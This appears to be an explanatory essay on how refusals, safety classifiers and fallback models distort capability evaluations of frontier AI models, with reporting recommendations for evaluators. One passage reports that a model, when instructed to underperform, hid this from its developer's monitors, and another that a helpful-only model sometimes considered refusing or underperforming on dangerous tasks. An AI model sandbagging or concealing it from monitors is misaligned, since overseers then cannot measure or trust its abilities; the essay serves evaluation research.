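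Astra's low scores on both tests probably reflect a real limit on its abilities. If refusals had held the ordinary version back, the helpful-only version should have done clearly better, and it didn't. The small differences between the two versions could be chance or a side effect of their different training. OpenAI used the higher score for the protein test, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating the model.

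Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for expert attempts to obtain dangerous help, trials with teams of scientists, and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the finished Mythos 5 for automated tests on new biological weapons, because it found that the model didn't refuse these tasks. An evaluator who tests a finished model for this reason should publish the number of refusals so that readers can check the claim.

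A helpful-only model differs from the released model in more than its refusals. Anthropic's version came from an earlier point in training, and the company expected its risk-relevant abilities to be similar to the released model's but didn't compare the two directly. The helpful-only model also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions.

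Evaluators therefore need to read the replies as well as check the scores. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of such a check on an earlier model. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained versions, the final version and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This kind of check may miss deliberate underperformance. When testers instructed Astra to underperform, it was able to hide this from OpenAI's monitors.

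### Classifiers and fallback models

Like refusal training, classifiers can affect a score. These are filters that developers run outside the model to look for dangerous requests or replies. An evaluator has to switch them off too to measure what the model could do. SecureBio tested Astra's biological capabilities with OpenAI's production classifiers off, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in September 2026 with the cyber classifiers off.

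Anthropic sells two products with the same parameters and different classifiers. Mythos 5 is for a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. When one of these classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to the latest Claude Opus model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The latest Opus model was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out.

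Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't react, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing programs that exploit security flaws, so an evaluator who tested only Fable 5 on cybersecurity would seriously underestimate what the underlying model can do.

Anthropic also reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

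Artificial Analysis labels its entry for Opus 5.5 "with fallback". In Anthropic's use of the term, this would mean that another Claude model answered the items that Opus 5.5's classifiers blocked. The score then belongs to the combination of models. If a share f of the items goes to the fallback model, the main model is right on a share a of the items it keeps, and the fallback model is right on a share b of the items it receives, the score is

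(1 − f) × a + f × b.

Suppose the classifiers block 20 of 100 questions. The main model gets 72 of the other 80 right, and the fallback model gets 10 of the 20 right, for a combined score of 82%. The main model alone scores 90% on the questions it answered, or 72% if the blocked questions count as wrong. We can't tell from these scores how many of the blocked questions the main model would have got right. If we use the combined score to measure its ability, we assume it would have done as well on them as the fallback model did. If the fallback model is weaker, as Opus 4.8 is on cybersecurity, the combined score probably underestimates the main model's ability.

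*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent evaluators handled this with Fable 5. They reported one set of results for tasks it completed alone and another for tasks where Opus 4.8 wrote some or all of the response. Fable 5 ranked highest on the first set and at or near the top on the second. Publishing both is better than publishing either alone, but the tasks Fable 5 completed alone leave out the subjects its classifiers screen for.

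Evaluators can easily miss a fallback. In the article's tests, the system switched models mid-task and recorded the change in a separate log, not in the response. A tester who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. By default, Anthropic's API blocks a flagged request to Fable 5 and returns a category that gives the reason. This is more useful for research than an ordinary refusal because the tester knows that a classifier stopped the request.

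Fallbacks would also complicate a size estimate. If a classifier mistook a harmless item about a pathogen for a dangerous one, Opus 4.8 might answer instead, and the score would reflect facts stored in Opus 4.8's parameters. Opus 4.8 might also refuse, as it often did on the obscure items in Li's test. The tester would then have no answer, even though either model might have been able to give it.

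### Factual knowledge and other abilities

A perfect correction for refusals would still leave a factual test as a poor guide to what a model can do. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that support procedural skills such as reasoning, and those that support command of language:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling.

This division is a simplification, since nobody can sort a real model's parameters into three groups, but it explains why facts and skills might develop at different speeds. A method for solving equations works for any number of equations, so better training can teach it using fewer parameters, but a model has to store each town's founding year separately.

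The Densing Law is the observation that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, accuracy on Li's test would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. That is about 15 points a year, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in parameters adds.

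The measured rise was only 0.13 points a month, and even the upper end of its confidence interval is about a quarter of the predicted rate. Two models of equal size released two years apart could therefore have similar scores on Li's test and very different reasoning abilities. MMLU tests factual knowledge as well as reasoning, so the contrast with Li's test is imperfect. Some of the improvement on tests like MMLU may also come from developers training models for that style of question.

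SecureBio's biology results for Astra show a similar gap between answering questions and doing practical tasks. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Astra scored 65.9%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5%. On ReproBAIT, which requires a model to reproduce published biological AI systems on its own, Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol reached 69%. The two comparisons aren't fully comparable, because the first leaves out refused questions and the second used Astra's helpful-only version. But an evaluator who looked only at the question test would have missed the improvement on practical tasks.

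Mythos 5 also scored 56% on the virology test, almost the same as the 57% scored by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the exercise that most worried Anthropic, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting plants from an engineered fungus using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general biologists produced better plans than any of the three teams with plant disease specialists.

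With only six teams, chance could easily explain that order. The result still raises the question of whether the model lets a generalist do a specialist's work, which no test of factual knowledge can settle. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new biological weapons, mainly because it rarely produced original approaches and showed poor strategic judgement. A model could have both weaknesses and still score highly on factual items.

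Longer tasks can also understate a model's ability even when it doesn't refuse. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter replies that left out small steps the scoring rules gave points for, rather than to a loss of ability.

Recalled facts can raise a model's score on a test meant to measure skill. In one cybersecurity task, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI thought that exposure to old flaws in training might have inflated Astra's perfect score on this set of tasks, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, which Astra couldn't have recalled from training. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second set.

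### What a model will do and what it could do

Evaluators need different tests to find out what a deployed model will do and what it could do without its safeguards. For the deployed model, refusals are part of the result. If the model refuses a dangerous request and keeps refusing when users rephrase it, the safeguard works, and evaluators are right to count the refusal as a failure to help. To find out what the model could do without its safeguards, they have to remove the refusals or calculate bounds that allow for them.

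Anthropic tested both a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 to see whether the model could run a covert online influence campaign. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one by itself, and that the fully trained version refused. Testing the fully trained version was necessary to learn how the released model responds to such a request, but its refusal alone would have left open whether the model was capable.

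Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the test with a helpful-only version and finds it more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. For tests of coding and computer use, Anthropic kept the refusal training but left out the additional safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result describes the trained model without those safeguards, so it doesn't measure the model's full ability or predict how often the finished product would help.

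| Version tested | Refusal training | Outside classifiers | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Removed or reduced | Off | What the model could do |
| Trained model alone | Present | Off | How the model itself responds |
| Deployed product | Present | On | What users receive |

Readers can tell these apart only if an evaluation report gives the following details.

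- It should name the exact version, say whether that version had refusal training, and say which classifiers were on. If the evaluators used an earlier helpful-only version, they should also report how it compares with the released model on harmless tasks.
- It should give the numbers of correct, wrong and refused items separately, with blocked requests and technical failures apart from the model's own refusals. Readers can then apply any scoring rule themselves.
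- It should state how the headline score treats refusals. For a safety threshold, it should give the scores with all refusals counted as wrong and with all of them counted as correct.
- If another model answered some items, it should name that model, say how many items it received and report its results separately.
- It should say whether the questions were open or multiple-choice, whether the model was free to refuse, and whether the instructions encouraged it to answer or to abstain.
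- It should give the thinking setting where there is a choice. Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering, as Help Net Security notes, so nobody can repeat Li's comparison of thinking on and off with that model.
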